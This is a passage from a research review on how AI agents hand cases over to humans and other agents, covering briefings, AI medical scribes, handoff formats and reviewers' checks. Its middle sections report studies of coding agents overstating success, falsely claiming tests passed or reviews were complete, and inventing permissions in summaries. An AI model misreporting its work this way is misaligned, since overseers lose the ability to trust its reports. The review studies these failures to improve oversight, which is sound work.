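Contradictions are harder still, since the reader has to remember one statement while reading the other. CX Network's *The five-minute handoff*, a trade article on customer service, recommends labelling what the customer said separately from what a company system recorded, so that the person taking over sees a conflict at once. In its example, a customer reports that a parcel never arrived, but the carrier's system lists it as delivered. A transcript may contain only the customer's side of such a conflict.

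Current products don't check whether the professional has understood the case from the transcript. In Microsoft's documentation, a representative receives an alert, reviews the conversation history and continues the chat. Zhu and colleagues point out that the documentation doesn't describe any test of what the representative has understood. The software would not distinguish a representative who stopped reading at turn 4 from one who had read everything.

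### Google's design for a structured briefing

In *Generative AI Synthesis of Automated Interactions into a Structured Agent Briefing*, published by Google, Raithatha and Kayande also identify passing on unstructured transcripts as a source of inefficiency when an automated agent hands over to a person. Their design puts another system between the agent and the person. When something triggers an escalation, a language model in that system analyses the transcript, the data held about the user and the automated agent's internal state. It then writes a briefing that can include a short summary, a diagnosis of where the automated agent failed and a recommended next step, which the person can select on screen.

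The internal state and user data can supply information that never entered the chat, and the summary can highlight what a reader would miss. For the insurance claim, the diagnosis might be that the cancellation came two days before the hospital admission, and the recommended step might be a ready-made message asking the customer when the illness began.

Raithatha and Kayande describe a system but report no trial of it. Their document appeared on Technical Disclosure Commons, a site where companies publish inventions, often to prevent others from patenting them. They write that the process may make handoffs more efficient, but they do not measure the time saved or the quality of the decisions. A handler who can act on a recommendation with one click may do so without checking it, and if the language model missed turn 31, the briefing would give the wrong date with no sign of the error. CX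 Network treats the full transcript as a poor document to work from but keeps it for audit and review, so the handler can still check the briefing against it.

### Does the successor need the whole record?

The most thorough test of this question concerns language models that take over each other's programming work. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) had one model begin a software repair and another finish it. They paired a cheaper, weaker model with a more expensive, stronger one in two combinations: Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. The weaker model started the repair in escalation, and the stronger one started it in what the researchers call downshift.

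The first model's edits to the files stayed in place in every handoff, but the incoming model received different information about how the first model had made them. In the first arrangement, it received the full trajectory, which is the word-for-word record of the first model's reasoning, tool calls and results. In the second, it received a summary written by the first model. In the third, it wrote its own summary from the full trajectory and then worked from that summary alone. In the fourth, it received only the original task and a note that a previous agent had worked on it.

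The researchers used 500 tasks and seven switching points, for 58,000 runs, including runs by each model alone. They measured how much of the quality gap between the two models each handoff recovered. For example, on the tasks that reached a switch from Haiku to Opus, Haiku alone solved 60.7% and Opus alone solved 79.2%. When Opus took over with the full trajectory, the pair solved 69.2%, which recovered a little under half of the gap.

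| What the incoming model received | Claude, escalation | GPT, escalation | Claude, downshift | GPT, downshift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trajectory | 47% | 36% | 50% | 79% |
| Summary by the outgoing model | 60% | 40% | 56% | 72% |
| Summary by the incoming model | 49% | 40% | 42% | 75% |
| No trajectory | 64% | 84% | 28% | 53% |

When a weaker model handed tasks to a stronger one, the stronger model solved more of them with no record of the earlier work than with the full trajectory. The difference was 3.1 percentage points for Claude (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.0) and 12.2 points for GPT (9.2 to 15.4). Replacing the full trajectory with the weaker model's summary raised the share of solved tasks by 2.5 points for Claude and 1.3 points for GPT, though the GPT difference could be due to chance.

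One possible explanation is that the stronger model builds on the weaker one's mistakes. It did worse when it inherited a longer history. With the full trajectory, early switches recovered 57% of the gap for Claude and 44% for GPT, while later switches recovered 39% and 30%. Telling Opus that a different model had done the earlier work raised the share of solved tasks only slightly, from 69.3% to 70.5%.

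Handing over the full trajectory was also expensive with the Claude models, because Opus had to process the long record again at every step. An average run cost $1.61, compared with $0.72 for Opus alone. Discarding Haiku's work and starting again with Opus cost $0.90 and gave the same quality as Opus alone. With the GPT models, a full-trajectory handoff cost $0.36, less than the $0.47 for Sol alone.

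In downshift, where a stronger model hands a task to a weaker one, dropping the trajectory reduced the share of solved tasks by 4.7 percentage points for Claude and 5.6 for GPT, compared with passing on the full trajectory. The weaker models also needed 1.6 to 2 times as many steps after the switch as they did with the stronger model's summary, presumably because they had to rediscover information the stronger model already had.

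In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) report results more favourable to the full record. They interrupted a model from the Qwen family at 181 points in 75 programming tasks and had three models of roughly similar size, including Qwen, continue from the same files. All three solved the most tasks when they received the full record of the earlier work and the fewest when they received only the files. Devstral, the weakest of the three, solved 34.3% with the files alone, 44.8% with structured notes and 49.2% with the full record.

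For the other two models, the gains from notes were small enough to be chance. But notes cut the number of steps by 20% to 46%, and the first prompt had a median length of about 10,000 characters with notes, compared with 87,000 with the full record. The results of the two studies are compatible if an earlier record mainly helps a successor who is no more capable than the predecessor.

These experiments don't show that a professional, such as a claims handler, decides better without the transcript, because the receivers were stronger models. A model processes the whole record repeatedly, whereas a person reads it once, skips parts of it and can phone the customer. An expert may well be swayed by an agent's early mistake, such as its remark at turn 4 that the policy did not cover the illness, but these studies did not test that. Separate experiments have tested human reviewers.

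An even larger difference is that in *The Handoff Tax*, the edited files and the full task description survived every handoff. A model without the trajectory could open the files, see what had changed and run the tests. The insurance claim has no such files. Until the customer uploads the hospital letter, her correction exists only in the conversation, and a handler who received neither the transcript nor a good summary could not know about it.

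Ganz and colleagues' tests outside programming support this distinction. In one, a user revealed the requirements of a task one message at a time, which is closer to how customers explain their problems. With the full conversation, Claude's stronger model recovered 86% of the quality gap, compared with 47% in programming, though it also had the advantage of answering after the last requirement had arrived. In a test of web research, GPT's stronger model recovered 96% with the full record. The researchers did not test summaries in these settings, so it is unknown whether they would have done better.

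### What only the transcript preserves

The transcript has the customer's exact words. At turn 3 she wrote "the 2nd of May, I think". A briefing that says she "gave the date as 2 May" turns a guess into a firm statement, so her later correction looks like a change of story. Words like "I think" can easily be dropped from a summary to save space.

The order of events can matter just as much. The customer changed the date after the agent told her that an illness before 5 May would not count. A handler who suspects fraud would want to know that. The handler should also know that she mentioned the hospital letter in the same message, before anyone asked her for proof. A summary that gives only the final date omits both facts.

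Exact wording also determines what the insurer has promised. "You will have an answer by Friday" commits it to a decision, and "this will be sorted out by Friday" could lead the customer to expect the money. A briefing might summarize both as "customer expects resolution by Friday". If the customer complains later, the insurer will need the original sentence.

Firm instructions can soften in the same way. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) examined handoffs between AI agents in which an earlier agent had said that work must stop. When a rewritten handoff put a deadline or plan ahead of that instruction, a separate auditing model found that information had been lost in 28% of 120 cases. The figure was the same when the handoff left the unresolved approval to the next agent. When the original instruction was passed on directly, the model found no loss. The study lists summarising among the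 operations that can turn a stop into a caveat. In the insurance claim, the customer might write "do not contact my father" and the briefing might say she "would prefer" the insurer to deal with her.

Tone is harder to preserve, and even a transcript keeps only part of it. A written chat shows that the customer's replies became shorter after turn 40, or that she apologised three times for mixing up the dates. A handler might read this as distress and phone her instead of sending another form. If she had phoned in instead of typing, much of the same information would be in her voice and pauses, which a typed transcript often leaves out. A recording would preserve them but take longer to play than the transcript takes to read.

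## What do AI-written summaries leave out or get wrong?

A briefing could give the claims handler the corrected hospital date and the booking record in a few lines, but an AI has to choose what to include and write it up, and it may do either badly. Many of the examples below come from AI scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's note. A scribe summarises a conversation between two people rather than one between a user and an AI agent, but in both cases a professional will act on the summary.

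### Kinds of error

An omission is something relevant in the record that the summary leaves out. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a consultation in which the doctor asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the scribe's note recorded a prescription and no allergy status. Omissions are hard to notice because the rest of the note reads normally.

An unsupported claim is a statement with no basis in the record, which medical studies usually call a hallucination. In an example from *FECT* (2025), a study of call centre transcripts, a model had to identify why a customer had called. The conversation contained only a voicemail, but the model gave the management system as the reason for the call.

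A wrong attribution attaches a real fact to the wrong person, source or event. In one of Fox and colleagues' consultations, the patient's maternal grandmother had had cancer, but the note said the patient's mother had.

AI-written summaries can drop expressions of doubt and so present a possibility as a fact. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) tracked medical text as language models repeatedly rewrote it. "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". Conversational hedges, such as the insurance customer's "I think", seem especially likely to be lost. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), summaries of Japanese YouTube videos lost conversational hedges, while formal hedges became slightly more common.

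A summary can also say that a patient denied a symptom nobody asked about. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a note that says "no chest pain" when nobody had discussed chest pain. A doctor who reads that note has no reason to ask about it.

Finally, a summary in which every statement is true can still steer the reader through its emphasis. In *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026), psychologists found that AI summaries of life interviews underemphasized emotionally weighty events and made people's experiences sound too positive. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), summaries resembled the beginning of the source more than the middle or end. The difference was small and the models are now outdated, but the wrong date in the insurance claim appears at the beginning.

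One error that Fox and colleagues found did not fit any published category. A doctor proposed a thumb splint, then immediately changed his or her mind and chose a wrist brace, but notes from two products recorded the thumb splint as applied. This happened in a single consultation, so we can't tell from it how often such errors occur. A briefing that made the same mistake in the insurance claim would give 2 May as the date of the hospital admission.

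### How much of its work does a coding agent report?

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, September 2026) analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects, with 355,942 tool calls in total. The researchers compared each agent's stated plan, the log of what it did and its final message to the developer, which they treated as its report.

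Their first measure is omission:

Omission = 1 − (logged actions that the report mentions ÷ all logged actions)

Omission is the fraction of logged actions that a report leaves out, so a report that mentions five of 60 actions has an omission of 1 − 5/60 = 0.917. Across 5,115 sessions, the mean omission was 0.906, so reports mentioned about one action in eleven on average. The median was 0.949.

A high figure is partly inevitable, because a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. The method matches each claim to at most one action, so a report that makes four claims about a 59-action session cannot score below 0.93, however accurate and useful it is. The measure also gives every action the same weight, so leaving out a routine file search counts as much as leaving out the deletion of a folder.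 The figure therefore doesn't show how much of what the developer needed was missing.

The second measure, recoverability, estimates what a reader could work out from the report. A language model saw only the report and listed the types of action it implied, such as reading files, editing them or running commands. The researchers scored this list against the log with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of listed actions that are in the log) and recall (the share of logged actions that are in the list):

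F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If the model lists five actions from a log of 60 and all five are right, precision is 1, recall is 0.083 and F1 is 0.154. The average F1 was 0.202. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe this as recovering about a fifth of the log, which is slightly generous, because a list with that score and no wrong guesses would contain only 11% of the logged actions. However, the reader was a model told not to guess, and an experienced developer might infer more.

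Omissions in the agent's report were only a weak sign that the developer would later change or remove its code. The omission rate was about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where that happened.

The reports also drifted towards the stated plan when the agent had departed from it. To measure this, the researchers turned the plan, the log and the report into sequences of action types. They calculated the share of the report's sequence that appears in the same order in the plan, and subtracted the share that appears in the same order in the log. A positive result means the report is closer to the plan than to what the agent did. For example, an agent might plan to read a file, edit it and run the tests, then skip the tests but report all three steps. Its report matches the plan completely and the log by two thirds, which gives 1 − 0.67 = 0.33.

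Across 2,327 sessions the median score was zero, and 38.7% of reports were closer to the plan than to the log. Scores tended to be higher the more an agent had departed from its plan (a correlation of 0.55), and the median was positive after the largest departures. Part of this pattern follows from how the score is calculated. When an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so the report cannot match the plan better than it matches the log. The positive scores after large departures are more informative, but they don't show that the agents intended to mislead anyone, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't claim this.

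The researchers also tried to measure how many claims in the reports were false, but their automated check failed. A language model classified each claim as supported or unsupported by the log, and a person then checked 99 of the claims without seeing the model's verdicts. The model marked 67% of these as supported, and the person 36%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree, was 0.185. The model accepted 37 claims that the person rejected, and rejected only seven that the person accepted. One rejected claim was "All tests pass", in a session where the agent had searched the test files but never run a test. The report could not have linked that claim to a logged test run as evidence. Because the model and the person disagreed so often, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion from the model's estimate that 35.3%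 of claims were unsupported.

These results may not carry over to the cases that doctors, lawyers or claims handlers receive. A coding agent can open dozens of files to make one edit, while an AI agent handling an insurance claim might make six lookups that all matter, so its report could easily mention a larger share of what it looked at. But a developer can inspect the changed files if the report is poor. In the insurance claim, much of the evidence is in what the customer said, and the omission measure does not cover dialogue. The researchers looked for suitable records outside coding, but one collection contained no text written by the agents, and the researchers did not process another in time.

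### False reports of finished work

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) had people compare 435 reports from the same collection of coding sessions with the records of the work. They found that 162 reports (37%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence, and 100 of those contained more than one.

The researchers also studied 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. In 69%, the agent had overstated its success, often after doing substantial work. One agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the result to the wrong copy of the project. Similarly, an agent in the refund case might report "refund issued" because the billing system accepted its request, although the payment later failed. Sorting out a disputed report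 took a median of three further user messages, and some cases took many more.

Reviewing a set of documents is closer to legal and financial work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents based on twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewed sets of files. Some sets contained code and others contained text, such as mathematical proofs. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap.

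Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects that the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had read at least part of every file. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thorough reading, so agents may do better on simpler work. Even so, a claim of "all documents reviewed" in a briefing is worth checking against the log.

Admissions of failure seem to deserve more trust than claims of completion. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which had coding agents build and improve other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure.

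### Error rates in medical notes

Studies that count errors in summaries of conversations come mainly from medicine. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) graded notes from simulated consultations against lists of key facts. *Human medical documentation significantly outperforms ChatGPT‐4o in critical clinical dimensions* (Camathias, Papp and colleagues, 2026) compared AI summaries with an experienced surgeon's. Only Fox and colleagues tested products from 2026, so the other results in the table are dated, and current systems may do considerably better.

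| Study | System | Sample | Omissions | Wrong or invented content | How severity was judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draper and colleagues | Seven commercial scribes, August 2024 to January 2025 | 8 acted consultations | 83.8% of errors | 16.1% of errors | Four doctors, on a scale from 1 to 5 |
| Anderson and colleagues | Five scribes, December 2024 to February 2025 | 14 simulated consultations | 76.3% of errors | 23.7% of errors, including partly correct facts | Two clinicians, on a standard harm scale |
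| Camathias and colleagues | GPT-4o, January 2025 | 20 patients, three ratings each | Accident details missing in 35% of ratings | Invented content in 12% of ratings | No separate grade; three specialists rated quality |
| Fox and colleagues | Three commercial scribes, June and August 2026 | 565 notes on 142 consultations | 23.1% of errors | 62.8% of errors | Written rubric, with samples checked by clinicians |

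In Draper and colleagues' study, omissions were usually less serious than hallucinations but much more common. Doctors rated 18.8% of hallucinations and 5.3% of omissions at least 4 for severity, which means a crucial effect on care. Omissions still made up 60% of all errors at that level.

Anderson and colleagues found that 26.3% of key facts were missing or wrong, and that notes had an average of three errors that could have caused moderate or severe harm. The worst error involved a patient with pneumonia and sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctor planned to admit the patient at once and start a specific antibiotic. The AI scribe made this firm plan sound uncertain, writing that admission would be considered and that antibiotics would start only if tests confirmed an infection.

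In Fox and colleagues' study, 31.3% of notes contained at least one verified error. The scribes had no access to patient records, which could have prevented some mistakes, such as invented names. Excluding invented identities and dates, 24.8% of notes contained at least one verified error.

These percentages depend heavily on what the reviewer counts as an error. Fox and colleagues had AI models propose possible errors and then test them, with instructions to reject any they could reasonably defend. They then retested 1,295 possible errors with the same model and evidence, but told the model to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share it accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. In this sample, the strict panel found an error in 27.8% of the notes, and the lenient reviewer found one in 96.5%.

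Two doctors' reviews suggest that the strict count of errors is too low. The doctors, one of them an author of the study, upheld 32 of the 33 accepted errors they examined. They also judged all 13 rejected errors in their samples to be real, although the researchers had picked these from the more important rejections.

Differences in method may therefore explain much of the gap between 23.1% and 83.8% in the table. Results are closer when studies count in the same way. In the pilot study *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, doctors checked 356 AI drafts of their own notes and found accidental omissions in 18%. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes.

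Doctors' own notes contain errors too. In a companion study, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the same researchers used AI models to compare 98 clinicians' notes with the transcripts, and every note differed in at least one material way. In Camathias and colleagues' study, the surgeon's summaries averaged 5.2 out of 6, compared with 4.5 for GPT-4o's, but they also scored poorly on the record of earlier treatment.

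AI-written notes can be longer and still leave out symptoms. *Ambient scribe in general practice* (van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues, 2026) reports on 535 consultations in the Netherlands, observed before and after doctors began to use a scribe. Most sections of the notes became longer, but the notes recorded 20% fewer symptoms. Most of the doctors said they had to adjust nearly every summary.

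Error rates can be much lower when the task is narrow. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that used video as well as sound to record which medicines a patient takes. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 items wrong (2%), and ten of those were omissions. Fixed items such as drug name, strength and dose probably helped, because an empty field is easy to see. They did not prevent wrong entries, such as a prawn allergy recorded as "nil known".

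An omission is more likely to go unnoticed in an AI agent's briefing than in a scribe's note. The doctor who corrects the note was in the room and may remember what it left out, but the reviewer who receives the briefing was not part of the conversation.

### Who should write the summary?

The reason for the handoff may not appear in the transcript or the log, so the agent that did the work is the natural source for it. But the coding studies are evidence against relying on the agent's account of its own success.

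The agent may also misstate what it has permission to do. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) examines summaries that agents write for a successor when their history becomes too long. The agents invented permissions in 0.1% of one model's summaries and 1.3% of another's, and invented restrictions in 1.2% and 2.4%. When Chu replaced the false permissions with neutral text, the successors' unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, although a later set of 48 runs showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11. In the refund case, a summary might falsely say that the account manager had already approved the payment.

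For most of the invented restrictions that Chu traced, the agent had earlier reasoned that an action needed approval, and the summary stated that guess as a rule. A separate model that saw only the transcript and the log would not have the guess to copy.

There is otherwise little evidence for using a separate author. Ganz and colleagues compared summaries by the outgoing and the incoming model but drew no general conclusion about which should write them. AI scribes are separate authors, since they take no part in the consultation, yet about a third of their notes contained verified errors. Smyth and colleagues tested a related arrangement in which a lead agent had to give parts of a review to other agents and combine their findings. More of the reviews covered every file, but depending on the model, 83% to 100% of the incomplete reviews did not disclose the gap.

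A second writer could still supply facts that the first one misses. In Anderson and colleagues' study, only 36% of the key facts were recorded correctly by all five scribes, but only 4% were recorded correctly by none. Most facts that one scribe missed were therefore recorded correctly by at least one other. The researchers did not test combined notes, which might also have included invented facts from all five scribes.

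Whoever writes the summary should work from the full record. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) examined chains of agents in which each received only a note from the one before. Agents left out observations when they did not yet know that these mattered. In the tasks where the loss was greatest, writing each note from the full record, without making it longer, recovered 70% and 82% of the loss for the two strongest models. Giving the writer more detailed instructions was no substitute for using the full record. The same problem could arise when a customer's case passes through several AI agents before reaching a person.

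A separate model can also check the summary, though this works better for false statements than for missing ones. Yang and colleagues built a checker with GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the record, using a list of typical errors. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. When they simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, those figures fell to 60% and 79%. The checker's results are much more encouraging than the failed check by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich. However, Yang's team both developed the list of errors and decided which claims were unfaithful, so the checker may do less well against other people's judgements.

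Omissions are harder for a checking model to catch because they leave no text to examine. In the companion study by Fox and colleagues, eight versions of a checking model scored pairs of clinical notes, one correct and one with a single planted error. They ranked the correct note higher in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was added or altered content, but in 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Ties counted as half, and guessing would give 50%.

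The checkers did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two such methods still flagged only 37% of the notes that had an omission, along with 6% of the correct notes. Both methods did poorly when the note mentioned the missing fact elsewhere.

A specialised tool may find more omissions, but it takes more of the reviewer's time. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a detector for omissions in AI summaries of hospital stays. Two clinicians examined its ten strongest suggestions for each of 25 summaries, and 56% of the suggestions seemed meaningful to at least one of them, compared with 33% for a checker that used GPT-5-mini. For 24 of the 25 summaries, the detector found at least one omission that both clinicians confirmed.

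The evidence favours splitting up the work of writing the summary. The agent would state why it stopped, a separate model would write the rest from the transcript and the log, and a checker would look for claims the record doesn't support and facts the summary omits. None of these studies tested that combination. In the insurance claim, this approach could restore the correction from turn 31 and the cancellation date from the booking record. It could not supply the date the father first became ill, because the agent never asked for it.

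## Do structured briefings help people decide better?

An accurate briefing is useful only if the reviewer reads it, understands it and decides better because of it. Most research on this comes from hospitals, where doctors and nurses hand over patients at the end of a shift. They can usually question each other on the spot, so their handoffs are an imperfect guide to a note from an AI agent. Several small experiments from 2026 are more relevant because participants reviewed the work of AI agents.

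### Handoffs between clinicians

I-PASS is a well-studied format for handing over hospital patients. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness (including what to do if things go wrong) and synthesis by the receiver. The outgoing doctor covers the first four points for each patient. The incoming doctor then sums up the case aloud, which gives both a chance to notice a misunderstanding.

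*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) studied the introduction of the I-PASS handoff program on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. The study covered 10,740 admissions and compared six months before the change with the same part of the year afterwards. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Harm caused by errors fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 events per 100 admissions. Spoken handoffs took about two and a half minutes per patient in both periods.

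Two details make it more likely that the improvement was real. Harm that did not result from an error hardly changed (3.0 and 2.8 events per 100 admissions), so the researchers were probably not just recording fewer problems. The physicians who classified each incident also did not know which period it came from. But the nurses who searched the records did know, and the study had no comparison group, so other changes at the hospitals may have contributed. Error rates fell clearly at only six of the nine hospitals, even though all nine had improved their handoffs.

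These results come from a whole training programme, so they do not show what a form can do by itself. The doctors attended a two-hour workshop and an hour of role play, and could work through a computer module. Senior doctors watched their handoffs and gave feedback, and a poster campaign reminded them of the programme. Every patient had both a written and a spoken handoff. Starmer and colleagues could not tell which of these parts were essential. A company could copy the I-PASS headings into an agent's instructions in minutes, but its reviewers would have had none of the training and would not have to sum up the case for anyone.

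The programme later spread to adult medicine. In *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2023) followed 32 hospitals whose teams received 18 months of coaching. The share of written handoffs that usually or always contained all five elements rose from 10% to 74%. Doctors in training reported about 47% less harm from poor handoffs, including a drop in major events from 1.7 to 0.9 per doctor per year.

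That is weaker evidence about harm than the 2014 figures. It comes from surveys that asked doctors to recall their most recent weeks on the ward, and the doctors knew whether their hospital had adopted I-PASS. About four in ten did not reply. Several authors also hold shares in a company that helps hospitals adopt I-PASS, though statisticians not involved in the company did the analysis.

Randomised trials have been less encouraging. In *Handoff improvement and adverse event reduction programme implementation in paediatric intensive care units in Argentina*, Jorro-Barón, Suarez-Anzorena and colleagues (2021) tested a Spanish version of I-PASS in six units. They used a stepped-wedge design, in which every unit begins with the old method and switches to the new one at a randomly chosen time, so researchers can compare units that have switched with units that have not. Across the 841 handoffs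 assessed, staff covered significantly more of the required items after the switch, but preventable harm stayed at 60.4 events per 1,000 days in hospital.

The risk ratio was 1.0 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.34), so the trial could not rule out a fall in risk of about a quarter or a rise of about a third. A benefit may also be hard to show in intensive care, because staff watch patients closely and may soon discover what a handoff left out. The 2014 study did not include intensive care units.

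Parent, LaGrone and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Standardized Handoff Curriculum on Improved Clinician Preparedness*, used the same design in eight intensive care units at one American academic centre. The odds that clinicians reported being unprepared because of a poor handoff fell by about 80% (odds ratio 0.19, interval 0.03 to 0.74, according to MDedge). Published accounts disagree about whether the trial measured patient outcomes. PSNet's summary lists no improvement in length of stay, time on a ventilator or reintubations, but a UW Medicine press release states that the study did not measure outcomes such as length of stay.

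Results from surgery are also mixed. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) analysed 705 electronic handoffs. Eight of nine quality measures were still better 18 months after the I-PASS programme began, but there was no significant change in readmissions or in several complications. *Daily handover in surgery* (Ryan, McHugh and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the wider literature and concluded that good handovers improve outcomes, though the studies used very different methods.

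A newer surgical format, SIPS, has more promising results. Medical Protection's *New surgical handover model improves patient outcomes, Irish study finds* (2026) describes a study of more than 2,200 patients at two hospitals. Twelve hours after a handover, 21.5% of patients had better vital-sign scores than before it, compared with 16.8% under the old system. After 24 hours, the figures were 26.8% and 20%. The researchers compared periods before and after the change, so they can't attribute the whole difference to SIPS. The receiving team usually summarised the plan aloud, as in I-PASS, and the teams also discussed the highest-risk patients first. An AI agent's operator could easily apply the same ordering by sorting the reviewer's queue by urgency.

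SBAR, which hospitals adopted from the US Navy, has been in use longer, but the evidence for it is no stronger. *Impact of the communication and patient hand-off tool SBAR on patient safety* (Müller, Jürgens and colleagues, 2018) found only 11 studies that measured patient outcomes. Eight compared outcomes before and after hospitals introduced SBAR, and three had a control group. Of 26 patient outcomes, eight improved significantly. The reviewers called the evidence moderate and found it most convincing for phone calls, where the speaker has to ask for something specific.

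Later reviews and studies have added little certainty. According to *Standardisation Strategies for Nursing Handovers in Paediatric Hospitalisation* (2026), most of the support for SBAR comes from adult care or from handovers between different professions. It also describes a simulation in which staff passed on more information in the same time with Flex 11, a set of cards with 11 categories, than with SBAR. SBAR's four headings may therefore be too few for some cases.

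*Intrahospital Handovers before and after the Implementation of ISBAR Communication* (2024) examines a format closely related to SBAR. It cites a survey in which 95% of nurses believed that the format had made patients safer, but concludes that hospitals need well-conducted trials to establish whether it does. Across this research, a fixed format reliably makes handoffs more complete and staff tend to like it, but the effect on patients is much less consistent.

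### How much of a case people remember

A spoken handoff depends on memory. In *Pilot study to show the loss of important data in nursing handover*, Pothier, Monteiro and colleagues (2005) had nurses pass on information about 12 fictional patients through five consecutive handovers. When the nurses only spoke, all the information was lost after three handovers. When they took notes, 31% of it remained after all five, and when they also passed on a typed sheet, almost nothing was lost.

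In *An experimental comparison of handover methods* (2007), Bhabra, Mackeith and colleagues repeated the experiment with doctors. After five handovers, 2.5% of the information remained when doctors only spoke, 85.5% when they took notes and 99% when they used a printed sheet. The note-taking result differs greatly from that of the earlier experiment, which suggests that how well notes work depends heavily on who takes them.

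A format can also help people remember what they hear. In *ISOBAR Implementation for Patient Handover* (2025), ambulance and other rescue crews learned a structured format for handing over children to emergency department staff. Before the training, doctors remembered an average of 7.6 key items 15 minutes after a handover. By the end of the trial, they remembered 8.9. Nurses' recall rose from 7.3 items to 8.3. Staff remembered more when the crews told them more, so recall may have risen simply because the handovers included more information.

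These experiments favour a written briefing over a phone call, particularly if a case will pass through several people. They don't show that briefings lead to better decisions, because participants didn't have to make any decisions about the invented patients. A printed sheet also preserves mistakes. If a briefing wrongly gives 2 May as the date of the father's hospital admission in the insurance claim, the fifth person to read it will get the same wrong date.

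### Finding an AI agent's mistakes

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* tested more directly how a summary affects the reviewer's judgement. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 people, using Magentic-UI, an agent that finds information and completes tasks in a web browser. All the participants worked for a large technology company and had some experience with agents. They checked answers to everyday questions, and none had professional responsibility for a case.

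In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and reviewed its work in the standard display, which lists each step along with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price for a child, so it estimated one. Only three people noticed, and none of them worked out the right answer. One participant saw that the agent was not using the official website and trusted it anyway.

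The second study compared three shorter ways to present the agent's work. A flowchart showed the main steps. A cited summary explained the answer in prose, with phrases linked to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for the answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. For the aquarium question, one assumption might be that the family would bring no guests. The specification is the closest of the three to a structured briefing. With all three, participants could also open the full record.

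| Summary design | Wrong outputs judged correctly | Correct outputs judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Cited summary | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The percentages for wrong outputs correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements. Each design was also tested on different tasks, so the specification may have had easier ones. Participants could answer that they had too little information, but the researchers didn't decide which tasks this was the correct answer for until after the study had begun. The comparison is therefore useful for finding ideas for a better display, but it can't establish which design is best.

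Participants' comments during the task are more revealing than the percentages. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". The flowchart showed them the process clearly and gave them little reason to doubt how the agent had carried out each step. The presence of evidence reassured others, even though they had not opened all the screenshots. In the insurance claim, a briefing that lists "checked policy dates" and "checked booking record" as completed steps might reassure a handler in the same way.

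For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the specification. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent could not tell, or a red cross if the agent had found that the answer contradicted it. Clicking a requirement took the reader to the relevant passage in the full record. Every participant judged four answers with this display and four with the original one, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants could use the web to check and had about five minutes for each answer.

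Participants judged 73% of answers correctly with the original display and 77% with the new one, a difference of two judgements out of 48 per display. We can calculate from the published averages that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The improvement came entirely from the correct answers, of which participants wrongly rejected two with the original display and none with the new one.

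With the new display, people's average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. They also caught errors faster, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. A reviewer who accepts wrong answers just as often, but with more confidence, is less likely to ask a colleague or go back to the customer.

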